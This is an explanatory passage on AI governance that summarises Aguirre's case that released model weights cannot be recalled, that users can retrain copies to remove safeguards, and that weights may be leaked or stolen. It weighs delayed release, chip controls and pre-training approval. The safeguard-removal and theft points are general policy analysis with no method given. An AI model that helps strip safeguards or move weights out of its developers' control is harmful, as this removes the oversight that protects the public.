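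A company can't control a model after releasing its weights. When it runs a model only on its own computers, it can correct a fault, refuse a customer or switch the model off. But people who have downloaded the weights can run the model without the company. The company can publish a corrected version or delete the original from its website, but people can keep using the copies they already have. They can also retrain those copies to remove the safeguards. Aguirre therefore wants regulators assessing a widely available model to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

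The order of decisions matters because a company can publish a model's weights after keeping them private for a year, but it can't take them back if somebody discovers a dangerous ability after they are published. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such an ability comes to light within a year of release. If the company waits, users go a year without their own copies, but the company can withdraw the model if the ability is discovered. Waiting is worthwhile when 5% of the harm from permanently releasing a model with that ability is greater than the benefit of a year's open access.

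One company achieves less by waiting if others publish equally capable models. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones, so any dangerous ability that depends on general capability may soon be available to everyone, whatever the leading companies decide about access. To prevent this, a rule would also have to cover the developers of open-weight models, including those in China, and take effect before they publish.

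Chip controls could partly solve this problem. If large clusters needed continual permission to run, the authority could refuse it to anyone using a banned model. But this would work only for models that need such clusters, and the hardware needed for a given model gets cheaper every year. A thief or a disgruntled employee can also copy private weights. Aguirre warns that once a developer has spent a great deal on a system, there will be enormous pressure to use it and a temptation to leak or steal it. He would have governments decide whether a system is too dangerous before anyone trains it, when there are no weights to copy.
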